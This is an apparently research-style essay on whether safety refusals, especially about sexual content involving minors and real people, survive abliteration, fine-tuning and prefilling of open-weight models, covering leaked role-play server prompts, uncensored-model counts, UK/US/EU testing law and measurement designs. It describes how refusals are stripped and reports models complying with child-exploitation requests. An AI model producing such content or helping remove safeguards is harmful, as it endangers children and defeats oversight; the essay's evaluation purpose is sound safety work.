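A refusal in a fine-tuned model may have survived from the original training, or the fine-tuner may have put it back. Only a surviving refusal is evidence of how well the original training resisted removal. The two kinds can look identical, so telling them apart requires evidence from the parent model, the training data and any intermediate versions.

Refusals can return without anyone intending it. Many hobbyists train on text written by commercial chat models, which includes those models' manners and sometimes their refusals. A model description hosted by FriendliAI reports such a case. A 27-billion-parameter model was advertised with a rate of 4 refusals in 100, but that rate applied to the model right after abliteration. Its maker then trained it further on data that included the reasoning of Claude and GPT-5 models, and the description says the released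 version "still refuses". It gives this as the reason for making another version, with abliteration as the last step. The writer was promoting that new version, so the account isn't neutral, but a refusal rate measured before further training may not apply to the released model.

DavidAU's altered Mistral Nemo has a similar history. According to its listing, refusals fell from 87 to 14 in 100, and the model was then trained further on a dataset of Claude's reasoning. The 14 seems to have been measured before that training, so the released model could refuse more or less often.

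Hermes 4 could have acquired refusals in the same way. Nous Research trained the 14-billion-parameter version from a base model, so any refusals probably came from the fine-tuning data, some of which DeepSeek-R1 generated. If this version does refuse requests involving harm to minors, the refusals could reflect the preference built into RefusalBench, or the model could have learned them from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

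## What role-play models produce in use

At least two community models have written sexual text about fictional children during role-play with users, according to prompts that leaked from badly configured servers in 2025. The leaked prompts show that some of these models don't reliably refuse such content within a story, but not how often they refuse. Child-protection bodies have found many chatbots that portray sexualised children, though they usually couldn't tell which model a chatbot used or whether anyone had altered it.

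### Two servers watched for a day

In March 2025 the security company UpGuard (2025) searched the internet for servers running llama.cpp, a free program for using downloaded models. Hobbyists often run it at home, and some accidentally leave their servers open to the public. UpGuard found about 400 open servers at any one time. On 117 of them, a debugging feature let anyone read the latest text sent to the model.

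Few of the 117 were in serious use. Fifty displayed a stock test question about physics, and 44 had no recorded prompt. The three with by far the longest prompts were all for elaborate erotic role-play. Each ran a different community model with 70 or 72 billion parameters, so they were probably separate projects.

New prompts kept appearing on two of the three servers. UpGuard copied them once a minute for 24 hours without sending anything to the models. After removing duplicates, it had 952 messages. It grouped these by their first 100 characters, which usually came from the system prompt that set up the scene, and counted 108 scenarios. The longest had 150 messages. Five of the 108 involved fictional children, and UpGuard says it found sexual role-play of this kind on two servers.

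The count of scenarios is approximate, because two scenes with the same opening would count as one and a scene with an edited opening would count as two. UpGuard also doesn't say how long the five scenarios were, so they could account for anywhere from five to about 750 of the 952 messages.

The AI Incident Database's *Reportedly Unsafe Deployment of Llama.cpp Reveals Interactive AI-Generated CSAM Roleplay Prompts* puts the number of scenarios in the hundreds, perhaps by confusing scenarios with messages. It cites only UpGuard's article and a WIRED story about the same research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

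### Why the leak gives no refusal rate

A single example is enough to show that a model doesn't always refuse. The leak also includes requests made in the middle of a story, whereas tests of role-play fine-tunes mostly used direct requests. But we can't calculate a refusal rate from the leaked prompts, because they don't show how many requests were made or how many were refused.

Role-play software commonly lets users discard a reply and ask for another. The discarded reply disappears from the conversation, and UpGuard would have removed the repeated prompt as a duplicate because it is identical to the first. If a model refused 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, a persistent user would need five attempts on average and would succeed within ten 89% of the time. The remaining conversation would look the same as one with a model that never refused.

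The system prompts could also have affected the replies. UpGuard doesn't publish the prompts, so it's unclear whether the models complied because of their weights or because of instructions to accept anything.

Someone looking for sexual content about children will also probably abandon a model that keeps refusing, so a server in steady use is more likely to run one that complies. The models UpGuard observed may therefore be unusually permissive.

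The other 103 scenarios also don't show that the models refused anything. They probably contained no requests about children, in which case they reflect what the users wanted. The figure of 5 in 108 roughly measures demand on two servers, and demand may differ elsewhere. UpGuard counted about 20,000 open servers running Ollama, a similar program, but reports no prompts from them. Outsiders can't observe how people use models they run privately at home.

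### How many uncensored models exist

10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. On GitHub, a site for sharing software, it found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model.

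The count includes only models whose makers deliberately weakened their safety behaviour, so it may miss role-play fine-tunes that lost refusals as a side effect.

Two studies from 2025 reported similar totals but counted different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 11,598 uncensored models, of which 8,647 were compressed copies. Its count included base models that never had safety training, such as Mistral's first 7-billion-parameter model, which had almost 20 million downloads. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched for keywords and found 8,608 repositories (the pages where people publish models). One keyword was "roleplay", which would also match role-play models that still refuse.

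The studies agree that there are thousands of these models, but the exact totals depend on the definition. A model labelled "uncensored" may still refuse some requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* tested 84 of the models it had labelled uncensored, and about 31% of their replies to harmful requests still contained a stock refusal phrase.

The share devoted to sexual fiction depends on where researchers look. The table shows the number and percentage of models or applications in each category.

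| Source and type | Total | Sexual role-play | Sexual storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs, GitHub applications | 1,643 | 76 (4.6%) | 16 (1.0%) |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, GitHub applications | 229 | 11 (4.8%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, web services | 52 | 37 (71%) | 8 (15%) |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, models | 11,598 | 3,446 (30%) | 2,369 (20%) |

The two GitHub counts agree closely, but both probably understate sexual use. In the 10a Labs count, another 37% of applications were general uncensored chatbots, which people can also use for erotic fiction. The figure for web services is probably too high, because the researchers found some of them through two directories of sexual chatbots.

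The model figures come from tags and descriptions, and one model can appear in both columns. None of the figures separates fiction about adults from fiction about minors.

The number of applications is also a poor measure of how many people use them. The sexual applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub averaged only 3.7 stars (roughly, bookmarks from other users), so most were probably small personal projects. But one subscription service described in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had more than 14,000 active users. Download counts are unreliable too, because Hugging Face counts a model again each time the same person downloads it to a new machine.

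### What child-protection bodies have found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and works to have it removed. In *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025), it describes 17 reports of AI-generated abuse images from one chatbot site between June and August 2025. A hidden part of the site offered chatbots that simulated sexual scenarios with children. Both the site's operators and its users had created these chatbots. The IWF doesn't name the language model the chatbots used.

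The 17 reports concern images, which a separate image model may have produced, so they don't show what the chatbots wrote. The IWF (2026) says its remit covers visual material and that it had no legal remit to test whether the chatbots themselves generated abuse material. It warns that text chatbots alone can simulate sexual conversations with children, and says its analysts have found companion chatbots modelled as children.

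The IWF identified 8,029 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, and it reports finding more images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. These figures have the same limit, since they could grow without any change in what text models refuse.

Graphika's *Character Flaws* covers text chatbots more directly. Graphika, which studies online communities, searched five character-chatbot platforms in early 2025 and found over 10,000 chatbots whose labels or role-play scenarios presented them as sexualised minors. Nearly all were on one site for sharing character cards, which are written descriptions of the character a model should play. The other four platforms together had just over 100.

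Graphika's analysts didn't talk to any of these chatbots, so the 10,000 character cards show what their creators wanted, not how often models produced it. Some members of Reddit's chatbot communities thought sexualised characters who appeared to be minors went too far, while contributors to a 4chan board showed little concern. The number of such scenarios on a server may therefore depend heavily on which community its users come from.

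### Answers from live character platforms

*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) tested 16 live platforms by putting 5,000 questions in 16 categories to their characters. On each platform, the researchers divided the full set of questions among 100 popular characters, then again among 100 randomly chosen ones. A model judge rated an average of 65.1% of the answers unsafe, compared with 17.7% for a group of ordinary chat models.

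The researchers asked each question twice in a row and judged the two answers together, which gave a character two chances to say something unsafe. If the two answers were independent and one unsafe answer was enough to fail, an overall rate of 65.1% would mean about 41% per answer. That is still more than twice the rate for the ordinary models.

The test provides little evidence about sexual content involving minors, because none of its categories is specific to that content. One category covers adult content, but the researchers excluded unsafe answers in that category when the character was permitted to produce such content. They also started a new chat for each question, so the results don't show what happens after a long story has developed.

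Unsafe answers varied between characters on the same platform, and this was related to traits such as age, occupation and personality. If the characters share a model, its weights can't explain these differences. The character's description probably matters, much as the system prompt does in other tests. Wei and colleagues also say that many platforms fine-tune existing models to allow less restricted dialogue. The gap between the platforms and ordinary models could therefore come from this fine-tuning, the characters or both.

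### Altered models and persuaded commercial models

A chatbot that produces prohibited material may run on a model with altered weights, or on a commercial model whose refusals a user has bypassed through prompting. Only the first case is evidence about what remains after a model is altered. In the second case, the model still has its refusal training and may refuse another user.

The same character card can run on very different models, so its presence on a platform doesn't show which model answered. Some of the cards that Graphika found recommended GPT-4, a commercial model that users can't alter directly, and one listed both GPT-4 and open-weight models.

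The clearest link between a commercial service and altered weights is the subscription service with 14,000 users. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports, based on user discussions, that the service had renamed two uncensored community models and offered them as its own. The paper also cites a report that the service supplied role-play prompts associated with child sexual abuse, though the service banned such prompts and had begun to remove them. Its more expensive subscriptions included commercial models such as GPT-4, so we can't tell which model someone used just from their use of the service.

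This problem is common, since 71% of the 52 web services in the study also offered models that were closed or had their safety training intact. UpGuard's evidence is stronger on this point because UpGuard identified the model on each server.

The IWF also found offenders discussing how they had used mainstream chatbots for technical help with image generators while hiding their purpose. This differs from persuading a model to ignore a known harm. If the request looked like an ordinary software question, it may have contained nothing that would trigger a refusal, and the model's answer is weak evidence about its refusal training.

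### Role-play about real people

There is much less evidence about sexual role-play involving real people. UpGuard doesn't say whether any of its 108 scenarios featured a real person, and the surveys of uncensored models have no category for it. Wei and colleagues tested privacy and defamation, but neither category measures whether a character will produce sexual content about someone who hasn't consented.

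Graphika found that some of the sexualised characters in its survey depicted real people, but it didn't test how any model responded to them. The IWF has found chatbot pages that displayed images of confirmed abuse victims, but this evidence is also about images rather than model responses.

The most direct lead concerns the commercial platform Character.AI. According to Futurism, the nonprofits ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative found chatbots there that posed as celebrities and had sexual conversations with users under 18. The nonprofits focused on the risk to young users more than on the celebrities' consent. Their findings suggest that a commercial service can fail to stop sexual role-play in a real person's name even when nobody outside the company has altered its model.

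## What can lawfully be tested about minors and real people

There is little direct evidence on whether altered models still refuse sexual content about minors, partly because testers may break the law if a model complies. The main laws on child sexual abuse material in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union concern images, so testing written output carries less legal risk, though still some. The UK has passed a law that lets the government authorise testers, but the scheme doesn't appear to be running yet. For real people, the bigger difficulty is that requests rarely show whether the person consented, so it is hard to say what a model should refuse.

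### When a model complies with a test

In an ordinary refusal test, a researcher prompts a model, saves the reply and sends it to a person or another model to score. If the request is for a sexual image of a child and the model complies, the researcher may commit separate offences by creating the image, keeping it and sending it to be scored. The UK government wrote in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when testing whether AI could produce child abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. Developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed.

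Text is easier to test, so Orr could put ten requests about child exploitation to six models. The models complied with most of them, and Orr then had to have the replies scored. Reading such material can distress people, and publishing the requests that worked would help offenders. Researchers therefore have good reason to keep both the requests and the replies private, but this makes their results hard for others to check.

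### United States

Federal law defines child pornography as a "visual depiction" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, as the Seventh Circuit noted in *United States v. Anderegg* (2026). A written story doesn't meet that definition, but it can still be illegal under obscenity law. In *Kaplan v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a book without illustrations could be obscene. Courts judge obscenity partly by community standards, so a tester can't be sure in advance whether a particular reply would be obscene.

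The Anderegg case concerned a man accused of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children who don't exist. A district judge dismissed the possession charge because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1969 that people may keep obscene material in their own homes. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2026. The charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending one to a minor still stand, according to El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil*.

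The ruling gives safety testers little protection. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told reporters that it covers possession at home, but that producing the material, downloading it or taking it out of the house can still lead to prosecution. A company that tests an image model has to produce images, usually on its own or rented servers. Even the protection for possession may not last, because both judges in the majority asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the 2002 precedent that protects sexual images of children made without a real child.

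For text, the risk probably depends on what happens to the output. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home and keeps its replies there is in a stronger position than someone who sends them to a cloud service for scoring.

### United Kingdom

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The only images covered by the definition are photographs, images that look like photographs and certain other prohibited images of children. A text model falls outside the definition unless someone made or adapted it to help create such images. The offence hadn't taken effect by late August 2026. The government's factsheet, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the offence targets offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images and won't criminalise AI developers.

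The Act also lets the government create a defence for authorised testers. They could investigate whether someone had made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, which would suit altered models, or test whether a technology could be used for that purpose, which would suit the originals. The government's first version of this power covered only child abuse image generators. In November 2025 it broadened the power to cover more offences, and the BBC reported that month in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* that technology firms and child-safety charities would be able to test models before release.

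The defence also covers text, as the Act's list of offences includes publishing obscene material, sending indecent messages over a public network and possessing a "paedophile manual", all of which can involve text alone. The last is relevant to Orr's test, which included requests for advice on grooming. In the UK, a reply that gave such advice could count as guidance on abusing children. A researcher might argue that they had a legitimate reason to possess it, but would have to prove this in court.

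The power to create the defence came into force on 29 June 2026, but it doesn't authorise anyone by itself. The government must first make regulations, and none appear to have been published by early October. It planned to put the regulations to Parliament for approval and then authorise individual testers without a further vote. It could attach conditions, charge fees, withdraw an authorisation and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The regulations could also cover fewer offences than the Act allows, so they may not cover text.

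Testing a model before release shows only how the developer's version behaves, but hobbyists alter models after release. To learn what an altered version would do, an authorised tester would also have to fine-tune or abliterate a copy and test it.

### European Union

Two new bans in the EU's AI Act apply from 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that generate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The bans include systems already on the market by that date, according to the information site *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

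Both bans focus on material people can see or hear. The ban on child abuse material takes its definition from a 2011 directive, which is mainly about visual depictions and live performances. The ban on intimate material lists "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material", as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A court could treat text as "similar material", but the word "realistic" and the examples make that unlikely. So neither ban seems to apply to a role-play model that produces only text.

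A provider breaks the rules if it intends its system to produce the material, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that doesn't require "significant technical modification". The regulation doesn't settle whether abliteration counts as a significant modification. Abliteration changes the weights permanently, but automated programs have made it easy. The original developer of a model that needed such an edit might escape liability, while someone who offered the edited version as part of a new system could be that system's provider.

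The rules give providers a reason to test, since they need to know whether their safeguards reliably prevent the material, but the rules don't clearly permit testing. Organisations that use a system break the rules only if their purpose is to generate the prohibited material, so a tester could argue that the purpose was to check a safeguard. The ban on child abuse material makes an exception where national law provides a defence, so what testers may do may differ between countries, but the ban on intimate material has no such exception. The AI Act already exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but national criminal law still applies to that work, and the exemption is of little use to an outsider studying a model that has already been released.

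### Harmless stand-ins

Some researchers avoid the legal problem by replacing the prohibited content with something harmless. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, studied whether removing pictures of children from an image model's training data would stop the model from producing abuse images. For ethical and legal reasons, they didn't try to produce such images and instead tested whether the model could draw a child wearing glasses. A model that can combine "child" and "glasses" may also be able to combine "child" with sexual content it has learned separately.

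This approach works for studying abilities but not refusals, because no developer trains a model to refuse pictures of children in glasses. A researcher could train a language model to refuse some harmless subject, then abliterate it and see whether the refusals survived. That would show how one kind of refusal can outlast another, but not how firmly a commercial developer has trained its model to refuse sexual content about minors.

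Creţu and colleagues also explain why no set of tests can prove a model safe. A proof would require trying every possible input, which isn't feasible. They suggest measuring how many attempts a determined user would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If an altered model declines all 100 requests in a test, its true compliance rate could still be about 3%, the upper end of a 95% interval. At that rate, a user who tried 23 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. For open-weight models, Creţu and colleagues also count the time a user needs to alter the model, and say developers should aim to make alteration as hard as training a new model from scratch. By that standard, a refusal that a single automated edit can remove offers almost no protection,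 however reliable it was before the edit.

Defining success is another problem. An offender might care about realism, a particular age or a likeness to a particular child, and a test has to turn such preferences into a scoring rule. Creţu and colleagues mostly used human raters, who could lawfully look at pictures of children in glasses. Raters of real abuse images would need legal protection too.

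### Real people and consent

A model usually has only the user's word that a real person has consented. The EU ban requires consent to be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and to cover the particular material. A chatbot can't check any of this from a request. If a user writes that a former partner has agreed to appear in a sexual story, the statement may be true, false or out of date.

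A model can respond only to cues, such as a celebrity's name, or the user calling someone a colleague or saying that the person would be upset. A model that relies on famous names will miss private individuals, who are probably at greater risk from someone they know. One that refuses every full name will also refuse many invented characters, and one that accepts claims of consent will comply when users lie.

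A refusal rate for "real people" therefore means little unless it is broken down by cue. Because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, the rate also needs a comparison with requests that a model could reasonably accept, such as the same request about a character the user says is invented.

Orr, Shi and colleagues, and Abliterlitics all tested altered models, but none of their tests has a category for sexual content about real people. The results therefore can't show whether refusals about real people are easier or harder to remove by abliteration than refusals about minors.

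The UK offences of creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent apply to images, not text. The Act's list of offences for the testing defence includes both, which suggests that lawmakers thought a tester might need protection even for making the request. Written sexual content about an adult raises fewer legal problems if the tester never publishes it, but creating it without the person's agreement is still hard to justify ethically.

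Researchers can avoid much of this by inventing an adult and telling the model that the person is real. This tests whether the model responds to words like "my colleague" without involving a real one. It doesn't work for famous people, because the model has to recognise the name. For them, a researcher would need a test that produces no sexual content.

### Recording only whether the model declines

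One such test examines only the start of a reply. The researcher can stop the model after a few words or, without generating a reply, calculate how likely one is to begin with a refusal. If an altered model still declined most requests about minors but few requests for adult fiction, and the original had declined most of both, that would be fairly direct evidence that the alteration removed refusals selectively.

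The start of a reply doesn't always show whether the model refused, since it may comply after a warning or refuse without a stock phrase. It could also begin a story and then leave out everything sexual, which this test would count as compliance.

A researcher can estimate these errors on subjects where it's lawful to read the whole reply. For example, if 20 of 100 apparent refusals about fraud contain the requested help, the early count for fraud needs a large correction. But the same correction may not work for sexual fiction, where models can leave things out more easily. Stopping early doesn't remove every legal or ethical problem, because the researcher still has to write the requests, and even a few words of a reply could contain prohibited material.

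### Asking the model to judge a case

A researcher can describe a request in neutral terms, supply a content policy and ask the model whether the policy allows the request. The model then needs to give only a verdict and a reason, not a story. If an altered model complies with requests for adult fiction but correctly says that the policy would prohibit the same story if a character were 15, it can still recognise the difference, whether or not it would act on it.

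Mittal found that even unaltered models' stated policies don't always match their behaviour. A model may have learned from ordinary text that sexual content about children is wrong, and could still repeat this after losing every refusal. Its explanation for a verdict may also be plausible but have played no part in reaching it.

Verdicts can mislead in the other direction if the edit makes words such as "no" or "prohibited" less likely. Suppose a model correctly judges 50 permitted cases and 50 prohibited ones before the edit, but afterwards gets only 30 of the prohibited ones right, with no change on the permitted ones. It may have become worse at recognising harm, or just less likely to output "prohibited". Researchers can help separate these explanations by asking for neutral labels such as A and B, and swapping the labels' meanings halfway through the test.

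### Reading the activations

A researcher can also study how a model represents a request without having it generate a reply, using either a harmfulness direction or a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations). If the probe separates harmful from harmless requests as well after the edit as before, the edit probably preserved that information, even if the model no longer refuses.

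The harmful and harmless test requests have to be well matched. A probe trained to separate sexual requests about children from requests about cooking could succeed by detecting sexual words. If the harmless set also includes adult fiction and ordinary child-protection questions, neither a sexual theme nor the mention of a child is enough to identify the harmful requests.

A probe trained before abliteration may score lower afterward because it relied partly on the direction that the edit removed, even if the model still has the information. Training a new probe on the edited model can show whether the information is still there in another form. But even a perfect probe shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it.

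### Pairs that differ in one fact

Testers can also compare cases that are identical except for one fact. To test age, they might ask a model whether a site for adult fiction should accept a novel, based on a one-sentence, non-explicit summary. A character is 25 in one version of the summary and 15 in the other. To test consent, they might request a gentle love poem for a colleague who enjoys receiving them, or for one who has asked the user to stop sending them. Neither test needs sexual output, and any consistent difference in the replies must come from the changed fact.

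The useful measure is the difference within pairs. Suppose that, in 100 pairs, the original model rejects only the version with the 15-year-old in 90 and only the version with the 25-year-old in 2, a difference of 88 percentage points. If the altered model rejects only the younger version in 30 pairs and only the older version in 2, the difference has fallen to 28 points. If the altered model can still identify the character's age correctly in every case, the edit has probably weakened the link between the age and the verdict rather than the model's ability to identify the age.

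Mild cases may not predict what happens with explicit ones. A model could accept the unwanted love poem because it classifies the poem as low in harm, but still refuse a sexual story about the same colleague. It could also reject the 15-year-old's story because of the number, but fail to detect the character's age when the summary says only that the character is in the ninth grade. Varying how the pairs express age or consent would show whether the model responds to the fact or only to a particular wording. It would also help to state the fact early in a long role-play conversation and ask for the verdict much later, since a model that detects an age in a single sentence may fail to apply it dozens of messages later.

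## What selective and wholesale loss imply about depth

If a refusal is easy to remove, it offers little protection against someone who has the weights. The model may still have recognised the harm when it refused, because an edit can break the link between recognition and refusal without removing the recognition. Selective loss is also ambiguous. If refusals about minors outlast refusals of adult fiction, the seriousness of the harm is only one possible reason.

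### Four meanings of "shallow"

Calling a refusal shallow can mean that it is easy to remove, that it depends on the first few words of the reply, that a few internal components produce it, or that it has no connection to the reasons for refusing. A refusal can have one of these properties without the others, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest.

The effort needed to remove refusals is the easiest thing to measure. Orr abliterated six models on a single consumer machine in under an hour total. Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten training examples.

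Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, cite 2024 research by Qi, Panda and others, who found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. If so, a model should keep complying when its reply begins with compliant words. Researchers can test this by writing those words themselves and letting the model continue, a technique called prefilling. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried it on Llama 3.1 8B. On one benchmark, the model fulfilled 13% of harmful requests normally, 20% with prefilling, and 85% after abliteration.

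The comparison favours abliteration, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as fulfilled if any version worked, whereas they tried only one cooperative opening. A better opening might have done more. But most of this model's refusals persisted after the one they tried, so they weren't confined to the first words, although edits that each changed a single layer defeated most of them.

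A refusal can depend on very few components and still be based on reasons. Cutting the only wire between a smoke alarm's sensor and its bell silences the alarm but doesn't show how good the sensor is. Conversely, a model could spread a pointless habit, such as refusing to discuss chess, over thousands of components.

Testing the connection to reasons requires changing what the model treats as harmful and seeing whether its refusals change too. Zhao and colleagues did this by adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B then refused up to 94% of them. The effect was much weaker in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were close to perpendicular (a cosine of about 0.1), so one isn't just a copy of the other. Arditi and colleagues removed Llama 3 8B's refusals by erasing one direction. Its refusals are therefore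 easy to remove and depend on few components, but they still respond to the model's own signal of harm.

### The argument from wholesale loss

The argument that easily removed refusals lack understanding has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a model refused because it understood the harm, nobody could easily remove its refusals and leave its abilities intact.
2. People can easily remove its refusals and leave its abilities intact.
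3. So the model didn't refuse because it understood the harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is true of many models, not all of them. Orr's edits brought five safety-trained models to 98% compliance, but GLM-5.3-Flash still refused half the requests for sexual content after Shi and colleagues abliterated it.

The first premise is weaker. It assumes that understanding and refusal are so intertwined that removing one must damage the other. If a model first recognises harm and then refuses because of it, an edit can cut the link between the two steps and leave the recognition intact.

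The best evidence for this is the fine-tuning experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which the models' signal of harmfulness hardly changed even after training on 400 examples of complying with harmful requests.

The evidence is thinner for abliteration. Kuo and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests still formed clearly distinct groups in the activations of an abliterated one-billion-parameter Llama model before it began to reply. This is consistent with abliteration breaking the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, although the groups may reflect only the requests' different subjects.

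Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing abliteration when they asked models whether a harmful request could cause harm. The models still gave the expected answer, "Certainly", after the refusal direction was subtracted. But subtracting that direction makes such words more likely anyway, so the answer may not reflect whether the model detected harm. Subtracting the harmfulness direction made the models answer "No". A weaker tendency to refuse can't explain that change, so it is good evidence that the direction encodes a judgement about harm, but it doesn't show that abliteration leaves the judgement intact.

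Some models also seem to recognise harm unreliably before anyone alters them. Used as a detector on harmful requests that unmodified models had answered, the harmfulness signal flagged 93.9% in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. Llama 3 and Qwen2 may therefore have answered many of these requests because they didn't recognise the harm. The detector is imperfect, though, and the requests came from SORRY-Bench, which includes some fairly mild subjects.

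The follow-up by Kuo and colleagues also complicates the idea that refusal can be removed cleanly. After the abliterated model had written 128 tokens, its activations for the harmful requests it fulfilled had moved towards those for harmless requests. It refused every harmful request whose activations stayed distinct. The researchers suggest that telling harmful requests from harmless ones is a key part of refusing. But by that point the activations also reflect the reply, so they may have moved simply because helpful replies resemble each other.

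If a model's recognition of harm influenced its replies through many separate routes, removing one direction shouldn't be enough to make it comply. The ease of removing refusals therefore suggests that recognition affects replies through only a few routes. It doesn't show how well the model recognizes harm.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "understanding". Some people think that understanding why something is wrong includes being disposed to avoid it. On that view, a model that correctly labels a request as harmful and then fulfils it doesn't understand why it is wrong, whatever its activations contain. But this describes the edited model, and the unmodified model may have both recognized the harm and been disposed to avoid it.

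The weight of the evidence depends on how differently the two hypotheses predict it. Suppose we start at even odds that a model's refusals draw on its recognition of harm. Suppose also that wholesale loss has an 80% chance of occurring if they do and a 90% chance if they don't. These figures are invented, but both should be high, since a good edit can remove either kind of refusal. After observing wholesale loss, the probability that the refusals drew on recognition is:

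(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47

It has fallen only from 50% to 47%. Wholesale loss would be much stronger evidence if we had independent reason to think that refusals based on recognition usually survive this kind of edit.

### Safety training as a removable configuration

Orr's paper for Alice goes further and concludes that safety alignment is currently "a configuration, not a property". The strongest support for this is that a model's refusal rate before the edit didn't predict its rate afterwards. Nemotron 3 Nano, the strictest model at first, became the most compliant. For a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, this matters more than what the activations contain. Most users don't need to perform the edit themselves, because edited models are already available. Orr counted over 4,800 models labelled as abliterated on Hugging Face, with more than 3.5 million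 downloads in total.

The best reply draws on Orr's own results. The edited models tended to give a warning before complying, which led Orr to conclude that detecting harm and refusing are separable functions. If detection did survive, and the warnings aren't just learned phrases, the edit removed only part of what made the original model refuse. Also, a model can really have a property that can be removed, just as it can really have the ability to do arithmetic even though further training can destroy that ability.

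Alice could answer that recognizing a harmful request protects nobody if the model complies anyway. A company that runs its own model could block requests that trigger the harmfulness signal, as Zhao and colleagues propose. But Alice would be right about downloaded weights, because someone who runs a model at home can leave that check out.

"Configuration" is therefore a fair description of how little protection refusals gave in the models Orr tested, but the evidence is not enough to show that it explains why those models refused.

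### The argument from selective loss

Selective loss seems to support a more optimistic conclusion:

1. An alteration removes a model's refusals of adult fiction but few of its refusals about minors.
2. Both kinds of request have a sexual theme, so a model that reacted only to sexual words would have lost both kinds of refusal.
3. So the model refuses sexual content about minors because it understands the harm to children.

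Nobody has yet established the first premise with a before-and-after test, because none of the tests of altered models counted the two categories separately. The closest evidence is the six requests about child exploitation that Orr's edited models still didn't fulfil.

The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. A model that answers one kind of request and refuses the other must detect some difference between them, but the difference could be a number below 18, a school setting or the word "child". A single refusal mechanism that the edit only partly removed could also produce this pattern.

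Assuming that every loss is either wholesale or selective, the invented probabilities above give selective loss a 20% chance if refusals draw on recognition and a 10% chance if they don't. Observing selective loss would therefore raise the probability that refusals draw on recognition from 50% to 67%. But at least four factors unrelated to understanding might make selective loss just as likely without recognition, in which case observing it would leave the probability at 50%.

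### Other explanations for selective loss

Refusals about minors may outlast refusals of adult fiction because the original developer trained the model on more of them. If so, a refusal's durability should depend on the number and variety of training examples, whatever their subject. Developers rarely publish those numbers, but a researcher could control them by training a model on thousands of refusals to discuss chess and a few dozen refusals to help with fraud, then abliterating it. If the chess refusals lasted longer, repetition would be enough to produce selective loss.

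If refusals about minors come from understanding, they should extend to cases unlike the training examples. An altered model should still refuse when only a character's school year, or a detail of the setting, reveals that the character is a child. It should also answer ordinary child-protection questions. A model that had only seen many similar examples would do worse as the cases became less familiar.

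Which refusals survive abliteration may depend on the requests the editor used to compute the refusal direction. A direction computed from requests about hacking and weapons may fit sexual requests poorly, in which case using different requests should change which refusals survive. If refusals about minors survived even when the editor computed the direction from requests about minors, a poor fit couldn't explain it. A poor fit also couldn't explain selective loss in a role-play fine-tune, since fine-tuning doesn't use a refusal direction.

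The more similar the refusal directions are, the less the choice of requests matters. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other categories, while the equivalent figure for harmfulness directions was 0.6. At a cosine of 0.89, removing one direction leaves about 21% of the push along another (1 − 0.89²), compared with 64% at 0.6. If all refusal directions were as similar as in this example, the choice of requests would make little difference.

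Other models look less uniform. Joad and colleagues found refusal directions in Gemma that were much less alike, though their categories were more varied. In GLM, some refusals persisted even when the directions came from requests on the same subjects, so a mismatch in subject is unlikely to be the whole reason.

Some apparent refusals may be failures of ability. If a developer kept sexual material about children out of the pretraining data, a model may write such material badly even after losing its refusals. It would tend to start complying and then turn vague, confused or tame, whereas a model that still refuses should more often decline at the outset. The sanitised replies in Orr's test fit either explanation, and checking how replies begin would partly separate the two.

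A gap in ability is unlikely to be complete, however, because a model may be able to combine subjects it learned separately.

The last possible explanation is that the fine-tuner put the refusals back. Nous Research, for instance, designed its benchmark to reward refusals about harm to minors. Restored refusals should be missing immediately after removal and appear only after later training. They should also vary from one maker to another. If ten people independently altered the same model, refusals about minors that survived in all ten versions would most likely come from the original training, while refusals present in only one version would most likely come from that maker's data.

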